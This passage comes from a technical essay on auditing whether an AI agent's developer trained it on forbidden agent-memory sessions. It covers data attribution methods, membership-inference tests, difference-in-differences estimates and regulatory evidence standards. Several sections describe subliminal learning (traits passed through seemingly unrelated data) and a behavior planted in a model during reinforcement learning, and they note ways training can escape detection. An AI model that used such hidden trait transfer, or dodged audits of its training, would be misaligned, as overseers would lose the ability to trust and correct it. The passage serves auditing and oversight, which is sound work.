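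The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upward in every direction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that neural networks usually violate this assumption, and that the standard fixes change what the formula estimates. A large language model's Hessian is far too big to invert, so EK-FAC approximates it layer by layer, while TRAK and TrackStar first compress the gradients by random projection.

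The computation required is becoming less of an obstacle. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) applied influence functions to a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, storing one compressed gradient per example and reusing it for every query. SkillCore's original collection had about 3.4 million sessions, so a large developer could probably run attribution on it, though sessions may be longer than ordinary fine-tuning examples. An outside auditor would still need the weights and every training record.

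### Following the run or comparing gradients

An influence function uses only the final model. Trajectory-based methods follow the training run instead. They take the record out of the one step that used it, step *t**, and carry the resulting change through every later step:

$$\text{effect}\approx\eta_{t^*}\,\nabla f(\theta_T)^{\top}\left[\prod_{t=t^*+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_tH_t)\right]\nabla\ell_i(\theta_{t^*}).$$

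Here η is the learning rate, *H*ₜ is the curvature at step *t*, *T* is the end of training, and *I* is the identity matrix. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the curvature along the change is 2, each later step keeps 80% of the change, and 11% is left after ten steps. TracIn needs less compute because it skips the product in brackets. It takes the dot product of the record's gradient and the output's gradient at several saved checkpoints and adds up the results. None of these methods assumes that training reached a minimum, but the auditor needs checkpoints saved during training, and the full formula also requires the order of the data.

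Gradient-similarity methods leave out the curvature. They score a record by the dot product of its gradient and the output's gradient, or by the cosine if the size of the gradients shouldn't count. In the four-record example, the staff list scores twice as high as another client's export (0.4 against 0.2), while the influence function makes it four times as important. Gradient similarity doesn't account for there being two such exports, each of which partly makes up for the loss of the other.

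Another approach is to work backward from the output. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) briefly train one copy of the model to make the output more likely and another to make it less likely. They then rank the training records by how much their loss differs between the two copies, without computing a gradient for each record. They tested this on four texts from a small model trained on literature by removing the highest-ranked records and retraining. The loss on those texts rose more than it did after removing the records that three other methods had ranked highest.

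With full records, an auditor could use any of these rankings to connect a forbidden session to something the agent does. If the rule forbids training on the session, its presence in the training records already proves the violation. Attribution can help show that the session also shaped the agent's behavior, which matters if the client alleges harm or wants the effect undone. The auditor can test this by asking the developer to retrain without the top-ranked sessions and checking whether the behavior changes. Without retraining, the claim depends on the accuracy of the ranking.

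### How well the rankings match retraining

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared trajectory-based scores with the real effect of removing a record from one training step and repeating the rest of the run. The largest correctable error came from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step separately. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and real effects, where 1 means both rank the records in the same order.

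| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The remaining error grows with the learning rate and with the number of training steps after the record. Scores are therefore more reliable for sessions near the end of an update than for sessions near the beginning. Deng and colleagues also derive an estimate of each record's error that doesn't require retraining, which an auditor could use to identify the less reliable scores.

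A score can also reflect something other than the content the auditor cares about. To test this, Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that supported a given fact or grammatical pattern. They checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly for outputs that depended on them. On average, the sentences scored higher than other text. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained it. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both things the fact connects. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten contained only one of them, such as Paris without France.

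An auditor who traced the padding might likewise get sessions that mention payroll or exports but not the 11-character rule. Those sessions may have contributed to the padding, but they would be poor evidence against a developer.

Deleting the highest-ranked records can be a poor test of an influence ranking. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked fine-tuning examples by their influence on whether four open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, declined to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They then intervened on the 2.5% of examples at either end of the ranking. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Keeping the instructions but rewriting the responses to encourage or discourage abstention changed the behavior strongly, and more than rewriting randomly chosen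 examples did.

The ranking was therefore useful mostly for showing where new content would have the most effect. An auditor usually wants to know whether the agent would have behaved this way without certain sessions, and the ranking did badly on that deletion question.

### Many sessions with the same lesson

Redundancy, which is common in agent logs, is one possible reason for weak deletion effects. If each of the four records in the example is copied 100 times, the fitted parameters don't change and the padding score is still 0.6. Leaving out one payroll session then lowers the score by only 0.0024, which the influence function estimates almost exactly. Leaving out 50 lowers it to 0.43, and leaving out all 100 lowers it to zero. The 100 individual effects add up to 0.24, less than half of the actual drop of 0.60, because each session has a larger effect once its duplicates are removed.

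A developer could therefore truthfully show that no single payroll session made any noticeable difference. The same could be true of each client's sessions if several clients use the same receiving system, even though the sessions together taught the model to pad the field. *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains that, in general, leaving out one record removes only the information unique to that record. Random variation between training runs makes the effect of one record even harder to detect. In a small experiment described in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), the effects of single records appeared only as tiny shifts in the average over many retrained models.

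Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured how redundancy affects the rankings. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, such as the value a made-up function always returns, so the model could only have learned each fact from the documents stating it. For facts stated in *N* documents each, they measured the share of those documents that ranked in the top *N*. As *N* rose from 1 to 50, this share fell from about 90% to under 10% for TRAK and from 70% to 45% for EK-FAC.

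They also added distractors, documents phrased like the test question but about an irrelevant function. These reduced TRAK's share to almost zero and also lowered EK-FAC's. In agent logs, wording common to all sessions from one product would act as a natural distractor.

BM25, an ordinary search method that matches words, did well throughout because each fact contained distinctive terms. An auditor of the payroll case should probably start by searching the records for the field name and the receiving system. But a text match doesn't show that a session affected the model, and a search could miss a lesson expressed only through the agent's actions.

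Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to a few important tokens. Tokens that state a well-learned fact have very small gradients, and averaging over the document shrinks their contribution further. The researchers changed the loss used for scoring so that these tokens keep a large gradient, and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting with distractors and 50 documents per fact, this raised the share of those documents that gradient similarity recovered from 1% to 100%. The new loss also helped on an outside benchmark, where removing the documents TRAK ranked highest and retraining lowered accuracy on the facts by 40% instead of 8%. These tests used single-token answers, but an agent's repair can take many steps, and an auditor wouldn't know in advance how many tokens to count.

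Even with better rankings, removing one redundant session won't remove the behavior. An auditor should group the relevant sessions, such as all those in which a rejected export led to padding, and estimate the effect of removing them together. The usual method adds up their individual influences, which leads to the error described above. Heo and colleagues add a term for every pair of records in the group. The term is large when the two records affect the output in similar ways. On six combinations of small models and datasets, this method matched the results of retraining much better than the plain sum did. It would not fix the payroll example, because it corrects for curvature in the output, and the output in that example is a linear function of the parameters. Retraining without the whole group avoids the approximation.

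### Experience learned by reward

In reinforcement learning, an experience also affects which experiences come next. If an early success with padding makes the agent pad more often, later attempts will contain more padding, and training on them strengthens the habit. In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Rege (2026) distinguishes two ways of leaving an experience out. The auditor can replay the original log without it, or let the altered agent collect new data from that point on. Rege proves that, in general, the result of collecting new data cannot be worked out from replays. In a simple choice between two options, a replay can even make an experience that helped the final model look harmful. The difference between the two results becomes small when the learning rate is low enough.

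Existing methods mostly score attempts within one round of training. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), for example, uses approximate attribution to filter the attempts that a language model learns from. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows that single-round scores can mislead. In a simulated moon landing, some samples looked harmful within a round but improved the final result. The paper's method follows an experience through later rounds and separates the experience's effect on the weights from its effect on what the agent does next.

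On two simulated robots, the method's scores correlated only weakly with the results of retraining. The rank correlations were 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. Leaving out the effect on later data made almost no difference, although this test covered only two rounds.

The results for language models are more discouraging. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behavior in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model so that its source was known. After a short supervised warm-up, the model got a bonus on a random half of its attempts during the first 200 steps of GRPO if it answered a nonsense word with a certain code. Attribution methods picked out the rewarded attempts at more than four times the chance rate. But ranking the training steps by the size of their gradients, without any reference to the behavior, did about as well.

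GRPO learns only from unequal rewards, which the bonus created, so steps with more bonuses tended to have larger gradients. The methods had found the steps where training happened, but among those steps they did no better than chance, partly because every attempt in a step shared one gradient. When Nautiyal scored attempts separately, the results changed between training runs, and even between two batches of attempts from the same model. Scores for only the planted code's tokens were more consistent, which fits the finding that most of the evidence is in a few tokens.

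In an earlier, closely matched experiment, retraining without the rewarded attempts lowered the rate of the planted behavior by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other attempts instead had no effect in any run.

For a product like Composer, a developer could repeat one update without the payroll client's sessions. The sessions in that update already exist, so leaving some out doesn't change the rest. Repeating several updates is harder because, after the first, the altered model would have produced different sessions with users, and nobody can collect those afterward.

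### When no declared record explains the behavior

The auditor will often have only the records the developer chose to declare. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies usually limit what they disclose about training data. Suppose the agent reliably pads the payroll field, and attribution finds nothing in the declared records that explains this. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) suggests that a model's behavior might reveal significant omissions in this way, even though nobody can verify the whole data pipeline.

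Behavior can also go unexplained when the records are complete. The model may have learned the rule in pretraining, before the period the records cover, or the lesson may be spread over so many declared sessions that none of them stands out. Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, demonstrated an extreme form of the second problem with image generators. They combined several models trained on different parts of the data, so they could remove a source's influence exactly by switching off every model trained on it. Of 3,731 generated black-and-white digits, 14 stayed identical whichever of the 190 sources they removed. Such cases were rare, but in their other image models the largest effect of any one source shrank as the training sets grew.

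The declared records may even contain the cause in a form nobody would recognize. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that appears unrelated to it. For example, a model can come to prefer dogs after training on lists of numbers written by a model that likes dogs. Attribution doesn't depend on what a record means, so it might find the source where a human reader couldn't. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues tested this on three models and several animals in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026). EK-FAC was the most consistent of the gradient methods. When it scored whole lists of numbers, it separated influential lists from uninfluential ones fairly well on a Qwen model, but on an OLMo model it worked only for dogs.

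An unexplained behavior is therefore modest evidence of missing data. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer left out relevant records, and that attribution would find no explanation in 90% of cases with missing records and 50% of cases without. Finding no explanation raises the chance of missing records from 20% to 31%. That is a good reason to ask for the remaining records, or for a log like the one proposed in *Training Witnesses* (2026), which would let a verifier check whether a given record was included. A 31% chance is not enough to accuse the developer of hiding anything.

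Retraining would be stronger evidence here too. The developer or a trusted third party could train several models from the earlier checkpoint, using only the declared records and settings. If none of them padded the field and the deployed model always did, the declaration would be incomplete or wrong. The missing part might be the payroll client's sessions, but it could also be another client's exports, a set of synthetic exercises or a change to the reward.

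## Testing what the agent knows and can do without its memory

The payroll client can also have an auditor test the agent directly. Suppose the auditor disconnects the memory store, and the later checkpoint still pads the employee-number field on its first attempt while the earlier checkpoint doesn't. The model probably learned to do this from something in the update. The auditor needs suitable tasks and a way to run both checkpoints, but most versions of the test don't require access to the weights or the training records.

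### Removing the memory

Even with the store disconnected, old notes can reach the agent through the system prompt, a saved cache or the files it works on. The client's repaired script already contains the padding, for example, so the auditor has to restore the version from before the repair. The auditor should read everything the model receives in each run. The developer can also save a random code in the store just before the test. If the agent can report the code, the store is still connected.

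The auditor should compare the earlier and later checkpoints, both without memory. Testing only the later checkpoint, with and without its memory, is not enough, because a small difference could mean either that the weights have absorbed the notes or that the notes have stopped helping for other reasons. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents with fixed weights whose past sessions a language model condensed into written lessons. On a simulated shopping site, one agent completed 20% of tasks without memory, 64% with lessons from 8 sessions, and 20% with lessons from 128. Removing the lessons from 128 sessions would have made no difference to the agent's completion rate, even though its weights had absorbed nothing.

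### Calculating the effect

The auditor needs one group of tasks that the client's sessions would help with and a matched group that they wouldn't. For the payroll agent, the matched group could be equally difficult exports to a system that the client has never used. The estimated effect is the difference between the two groups' improvements:

$$\text{effect}=\left(S^{\text{exp}}_{\text{later}}-S^{\text{exp}}_{\text{earlier}}\right)-\left(S^{\text{match}}_{\text{later}}-S^{\text{match}}_{\text{earlier}}\right),$$

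where *S* is a success rate, "exp" marks the tasks related to the experience and "match" marks the others. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Tasks (100 in each group) | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the payroll sessions | 30% | 65% | +35 points |
| Matched | 35% | 50% | +15 points |

The effect is 20 percentage points. If every run is independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 1 to 39 points, so even a large effect is uncertain with 100 tasks per group. At similar success rates, detecting a 20-point effect 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, takes about 140 tasks per group. Detecting a 5-point effect takes about 2,300 per group, which is probably more than one client could supply.

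Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, applied the same formula to the probabilities that models assign to training text. The main assumption, called parallel trends, is that without training on the records, both groups would have changed by the same amount on average, even if they started at different levels. An auditor with two checkpoints from before the sessions can check whether the groups changed equally from one checkpoint to the other. The estimate is an average over a group of records, so it can't establish that the developer trained on any one session.

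### Facts that only the session contained

The auditor tests for facts by asking for details the model could have learned only from the session, such as the name of an internal script or the client's label for a failed export. The 11-character rule is a weaker test because few lengths are plausible, so a model could guess it.

The auditor can measure the rate of lucky guesses by putting the same questions to models that can't know the answers, such as the earlier checkpoint and other developers' models from before the session. Suppose those models answer 10% of the questions correctly and the later checkpoint answers 5 out of 12. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting at least 5 right by luck is about 0.4%. A randomly planted marker gives a more reliable probability, because the 10% is an estimate and another developer's model may guess differently.

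Wrong answers about a session's details are weak evidence that the developer didn't train on that session, because those details may have appeared only in tool results, which developers often leave out of the loss.

### Skills

Success rates alone may not reveal a learned skill. The earlier checkpoint might also complete the payroll export, but only after repeating the two failed repairs from the original session. The auditor should therefore also count each checkpoint's steps and errors.

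An unhelpful habit can be better evidence than a helpful one, because a generally better agent would have no particular reason to pick it up. For example, the auditor could set up an imitation of the client's system that accepts only 9 characters and see whether the agent still pads to 11 at first.

In Guo and colleagues' Minecraft tests, PEAM completed 23 of 33 trials, while an agent with no memory completed only 2. That gap is too large to be chance, but it isn't a clean measure of what PEAM's adapters learned. The agent without memory ran on GPT-4o, whereas the adapters belong to a smaller Qwen model, and PEAM hands tasks to GPT-4o when the adapters fail. A cleaner test would be to run the Qwen model with and without its adapters, with the handover turned off.

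PEAM also shows an example of learning that a success test would miss. Guo and colleagues trained one adapter only to prefer corrected attempts over failed ones. It preferred the corrected attempts on new tasks, but wrote code in the required format in none of 12 cases. When they added training to imitate successful attempts, it used the required format in all 12.

SkillCore comes closer to the basic experiment because Liu and colleagues compared the same model before and after training, withholding the skill text both times. The 8-billion-parameter model trained only on edited sessions did better on 282 of 348 tasks and worse on 55. Its average score from the AI judge rose by 1.23 points on a five-point scale. A 72-billion-parameter model gained only 0.45 points.

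An auditor could learn little from these gains about which skills were in the training data, because the smaller model did about as well on skills absent from its final training set as on those included. An auditor who used the absent skills as matched tasks would have estimated an effect close to zero, despite the large improvement.

After the training, the model also tried to load a skill on only 13.2% of 228 tasks that depended on private information or special tools, down from 50.0%. An auditor could look for a similar drop by reconnecting the memory store and counting how often each checkpoint queries it. But the rate returned to 52.6% when Liu and colleagues mixed sessions with the skill text intact into the training, so a developer could train on agent experience without causing this drop.

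### Text and active reconstruction

To test whether the model has absorbed a record's text, the auditor gives it the opening and checks whether it produces the rest. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues sample several continuations and measure how much of the real ending appears in them (*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, 2025). This method works with an API that returns only text.

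A model that correctly continues a record may not have been trained on it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word from the first half. They removed every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of the passages. Many of these had near-duplicates in the remaining data, and others followed predictable patterns such as counting. A stricter filter, which also removed partial matches, reduced the share to about 1%. Agent logs also contain many near-duplicates because the same commands and error messages recur.

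A model may also have a trace of a record without producing it when prompted. Active reconstruction, introduced in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, tries to bring out such traces by training a copy of the model further. The auditor therefore needs the weights. Yin, Morris and colleagues split each suspect record into an opening and an ending. The copy writes several continuations of the opening, and each earns the reward

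$$r(\hat y)=\max_{0\le j\le K}\operatorname{sim}(\hat y,g_j).$$

Here *ŷ* is the continuation, *g*₀ is the real ending, *g*₁ to *g*_K are endings from other suspect records, and sim measures the overlap in wording on a scale from 0 to 1. A continuation earns 0.6 if its overlap with the real payroll ending is 0.6, and it earns the same for an equal overlap with another session's ending. The reward alone doesn't identify the right ending, but a model that has already trained on the session should produce the right ending more easily. After this training, the auditor samples new continuations and scores them against the real endings. A second version gives the real ending more weight when an ordinary membership test already suggests that the model trained on the record.

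Reinforcement learning is important to the method. When Yin and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning instead, detection got worse as training continued, probably because the copy learned members and non-members alike.

The table shows AUCs for the second version, except in the last row, which uses the first. "Reworded" means the auditor had only a paraphrase of the record.

| Suspect records | Active reconstruction | Sampling without extra training | Loss compared with a reference model |
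|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad problems | 0.705 | 0.595 | 0.703 |
| Olympiad problems, reworded | 0.685 | 0.582 | 0.601 |
| AIME problems | 0.859 | 0.727 | 0.678 |
| Users' chats with an AI model | 0.656 | 0.569 | 0.662 |
| Reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.904 | 0.700 |

The highest scores come from the least reliable comparisons. In the last row, the non-members were another model's reasoning on the same problems, so the test may have detected DeepSeek's style instead of particular records. The AIME members and non-members came from different years, 2021 to 2024 for members and 2025 for non-members. The olympiad problems are a fairer test because Yin and colleagues split them at random.

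On the original olympiad wording and the user chats, an ordinary loss test with a reference model did as well as active reconstruction and needed no extra training. Active reconstruction did better on the reworded problems, which could matter to a payroll client whose copy of the session differs from the developer's. But an AUC of about 0.7 is too low to justify accusing a developer based on one record.

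### Other explanations for a gain

The agent may simply have become better at its work in general. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of improvement in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, while studying the effect of training a model on rewritten test problems. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 ordinary examples and another on the same set with 500 examples replaced by rewritten versions of half the problems in a reasoning test. On that half, the first copy improved by 5.0 points without seeing any of the problems, and the second finished 13.2 points above the first. An auditor who looked only at the second copy before and after training would have attributed all 18 points to the rewritten problems.

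Matched tasks remove this general improvement, but they can also remove part of the real effect. In another experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues trained the open model Olmo 3 on exact copies of half the problems in the same test. Its accuracy rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on that half and to 87.3% on the other half. The difference-in-differences estimate is 0.6 points, although the training raised accuracy by about 22 points. Similarly, if the payroll lesson helps with exports in general, the matched exports will improve too and the estimate will shrink.

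The auditor can add a third group of less similar tasks to see how far the improvement extends. The model must already do reasonably well on them. Olmo 3's score on a separate set of detective puzzles stayed flat, but it started near chance, so an improvement might not have shown up.

The estimate can also rise because performance on the matched tasks gets worse. In a version of the Qwen3 experiment on Olmo 3, the copy trained on rewritten problems scored 11.4 points higher than the ordinary copy on problems that neither had trained on. Part of that gap arose because the ordinary copy's accuracy had fallen from 57.4% to 51.0%. The auditor should therefore report the change in each group as well as the final estimate.

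Public data could contain the same lesson. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data for items that would teach a model to solve a given test problem, even if the wording was different. They found at least one for every problem in a set of Python exercises and for 76% of problems from the competition site CodeForces. The best standard filter for removing test problems from training data caught at most 6.5% of these items. So if a developer searches the public data for "11 characters" and finds nothing, the data could still contain the rule in other words.

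The earlier checkpoint helps here because it was already trained on the public data used before the update. If it can't pad the field correctly but the updated model can, a public manual explains the difference only if the developer added the manual to the training data for the update, or if the update made the model better at using what it already knew.

The hardest explanation to rule out is that the agent learned the lesson from another client with the same receiving system. To rule it out, the auditor would need to test for details specific to the payroll client, or have the developer repeat the update without that client's sessions. Repeating the update would also control for general improvement and public sources, as long as the developer changed nothing else.

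### Traits learned from unrelated data

A test that looks only for the content of the sessions can miss subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through seemingly unrelated data. In experiments with lists of numbers, researchers typically tell a teacher model to love a certain animal, discard any output that contains something other than numbers, and train a student model on the rest.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, point out that this is a form of context distillation, in which a student learns to behave as if it had the teacher's prompt. The teacher's prompt slightly changes the probabilities of the numbers it writes. Let *s*\* be that prompt and *s* any other prompt. The average loss of the original model on the teacher's outputs is

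$$\text{loss}(s)=\text{constant}+\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\bigr),$$

where *x* is a request to continue a list. The second term is zero when *s* is the teacher's own prompt, so in theory an auditor could recover that prompt by searching for the one that best predicts the numbers.

Their method, SALVE, approximates this search. It trains a set of vectors to take the place of the prompt, asks the model to put them into words, and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, while seven of the eight other methods they tried never recovered a prompt that did. SALVE also worked on some datasets that had not changed the student's preference, so an auditor with the training data might find a trait that no test of the student would reveal.

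In on-policy distillation, the teacher also sees text that the student doesn't, such as an agent's notes. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), a student trained this way on lists of digits picked up a bias from its teacher's prompt, and needed fewer examples than with a fixed set of teacher outputs. So a developer who removes every training task that mentions payroll could still pass on some influence from the payroll notes. But the experiments transferred preferences and biases, so they give little reason to expect a student to learn an exact field length from unrelated tasks.

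Reading the training data wouldn't reveal this influence, and Hadley and Gultepe (2026) say the same of standard data audits in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. But they also find that the gradients of such data correlate with the direction in which they had pushed the teacher's activations. Comparing checkpoints may work too. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, the cat-loving model had trained only on numbers, but the difference in activations between checkpoints still produced the words "cat" and "kitty".

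Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depended on the size of the adapter and disappeared when they updated all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. They trained one Qwen model to favor wolves, using a system prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT. The trained model named wolves in 97.9% of answers with that prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's usual prompt. With an empty prompt, it did so in 13.0%, compared with 8.9% before training. Auditors who remove an agent's memory should therefore keep the rest of its normal system prompt, because the behavior they are looking for may not appear without it.

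### Asking the model about its training

An auditor could also ask the model whether it was trained on a particular session, but the answer is weak evidence. Training on a transcript changes how the model responds to similar text, but doesn't give it a list of its training data to consult. Its answer may depend on how plausible the session sounds, how the auditor words the question and what the developer has taught it to say about its training.

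The auditor can measure this by also asking about invented sessions. Suppose the model answers yes for 60% of the sessions it was trained on and 50% of similar invented ones. If the auditor initially sees a 50% chance that the developer trained on the payroll session, a yes raises that to only about 55%.

Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a fine-tuned model can sometimes describe its new behavior, and adapters trained to report changes can make such descriptions more reliable. In the activation-difference experiments, however, an investigating agent that could only question the models almost never got specific details right. Even if the payroll agent correctly reports that it pads employee numbers to 11 characters, it may not be able to tell whose session it learned this from.

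## What evidence would let a regulator enforce the prohibition

An outside auditor has only the access the developer allows. A law could give a regulator much more, including every checkpoint, the training records and the power to have part of a training run repeated. How much of this the regulator needs depends on what the rule forbids.

### Existing rules and proposals

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest US proposal in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* calls for a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems during the pause. This resembles a ban on any change to the weights, but it goes further because it would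 also stop training in the laboratory. The proposal generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter for each training token, so an agent built on a model of that size would be exempt.

According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own objectives or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. Khanna describes the target as AI that can train itself, and told NBC that nobody can build it yet, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. A rule against training on agent memories is the nearest match, but much depends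 on how the law defines AI that can train itself. A court might treat PEAM, which starts training automatically when a skill begins to fail, differently from Composer, which Cursor's developers train on users' responses through a pipeline they run.

Two other bills would produce evidence without banning any training. According to the Office of Representative Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have NIST track how AI systems contribute to building their successors. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to restrict or shut down dangerous systems. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, a developer under such an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operational records, and officials could check compliance through on-site inspections and forensic reviews. That duty would begin too late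 for an investigation into agent memories if the developer had already deleted the checkpoints from the training run.

The EU AI Act allows systems to learn after release, within limits. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must pass an assessment before release and another after any "substantial modification". *Recital 128* exempts changes in a system that keeps learning if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. *Article 15* requires providers to limit the risk that biased outputs feed into the system's later inputs.

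CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a hiring tool. Retraining it on the latest year of applications might be routine. Adding employees' performance reviews and video analysis, and using the tool for promotions, would probably be a substantial modification if the provider hadn't planned for it. CERRE adds that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment, so a provider that describes its planned learning broadly may need fewer new assessments later. The high-risk rules will apply from late 2027 or 2028 under the amendments in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

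The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has ordered companies to delete models. In 2021, it required the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. These orders resemble a ban on training with specified memories, but the FTC based the cases on the companies' conduct, not on traces of the data in the models. For a product like Composer, a similar order could cover every checkpoint after the violation, since each one starts from the previous one's weights.

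Providers' promises to business customers are similarly narrow. Chen and colleagues, who developed behavioral canaries, cite statements by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft that, by default, they don't train foundation models on these customers' documents and interactions. The FTC could treat a broken promise as a deceptive practice and pursue it without a new law.

| Rule or proposal | Closest form of the prohibition | What a regulator would have to establish |
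|---|---|---|
| Pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No change to the weights | That the developer trained or modified a covered model |
| Human Control Over AI Act | No training on agent memories, if the definition covers it | That the agent's own activity supplied its training |
| EU AI Act | Changes to the weights only within declared limits | That an update went beyond what the assessment covered |
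| FTC deletion orders | No training on specified memories | That the company used the data improperly to develop a model |
| Providers' promises | No training on specified memories | That training included protected customers' data |

### Proving a violation and showing compliance

One good piece of evidence can prove a violation. If the developer's records list a prohibited session as a training item, the regulator doesn't need statistical evidence. To show compliance, the developer has to account for all the training, because a single session missing from the records could be a prohibited one. Tests of the finished model are therefore more useful for finding violations than for showing compliance, for which records of the training process are most useful.

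A positive test result is convincing only if violations are common enough or false alarms rare enough. If a share π of developers violate the rule, the probability that a developer with a positive result is a violator is

$$P(\text{violation}\mid\text{positive})=\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the test's true-positive and false-positive rates. The behavioral canary test caught 67% of violators at a false-positive rate of 10%. Suppose a regulator applies it to 1,000 developers, of whom 50 are violators. It would correctly flag about 34 violators and wrongly flag 95 of the 950 compliant developers, so only 26% of the flagged developers would have broken the rule.

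| Share of developers who violate | Chance of a violation after a positive result | Chance of a violation after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 27% |
| 20% | 63% | 8% |
| 5% | 26% | 2% |
| 1% | 6% | 0.4% |

Chen and colleagues' 87% figure depends on half of the models in their experiment being violators, and nobody knows the real share. Chen and colleagues argue that developers have a practical reason to break such a rule, since the documents give a model a stronger training signal than questions and answers alone. But a regulator can't assume that half of developers break it. A 26% chance of a violation may justify asking for records, but it is far too low to justify a fine.

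Lowering the false-positive rate helps more than catching additional violators. In the same experiment, the detection rate stayed about the same when the false-positive rate fell from 10% to 1%. At 67% detection and 1% false positives, a positive result would raise the probability of a violation from 5% to 78%. That figure is unreliable because 50 compliant models are too few to measure a 1% false-positive rate. Randomly drawn markers avoid this problem. Even if a marker test caught only 20% of violators, a positive result would raise the probability from 5% to 91% if the test's false-positive rate were 0.1%.

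Frequent testing produces more false alarms. A developer that releases a checkpoint every five hours releases 144 in 30 days. If a regulator tested each one at a 5% false-positive rate, a compliant developer would fail about seven of those tests. The regulator should set a false-alarm rate for the whole period and use a much stricter threshold for each test.

Identifying the sessions a developer used is also harder than showing that it used some of them. Banaei and colleagues tried to list individual training documents while keeping the expected share of false entries to about 5%. Half of the documents they screened were members, meaning the model had trained on them, and they had a reference model nearly identical to the one they were testing. Using their main score, they identified none of the 4,832 members. Using a version that accounted for each document's noise, they identified 54 members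 and wrongly listed 3 non-members, but they identified almost none when only 5% of the documents were members.

### What a null result can rule out

If a test finds nothing, the regulator needs to know what it could have found. The smallest detectable effect is the smallest effect that the test would catch with a stated probability, usually 80%. For a comparison of matched pairs with a 5% false-alarm rate, it is about

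$$\text{smallest detectable effect}=(1.645+0.842)\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

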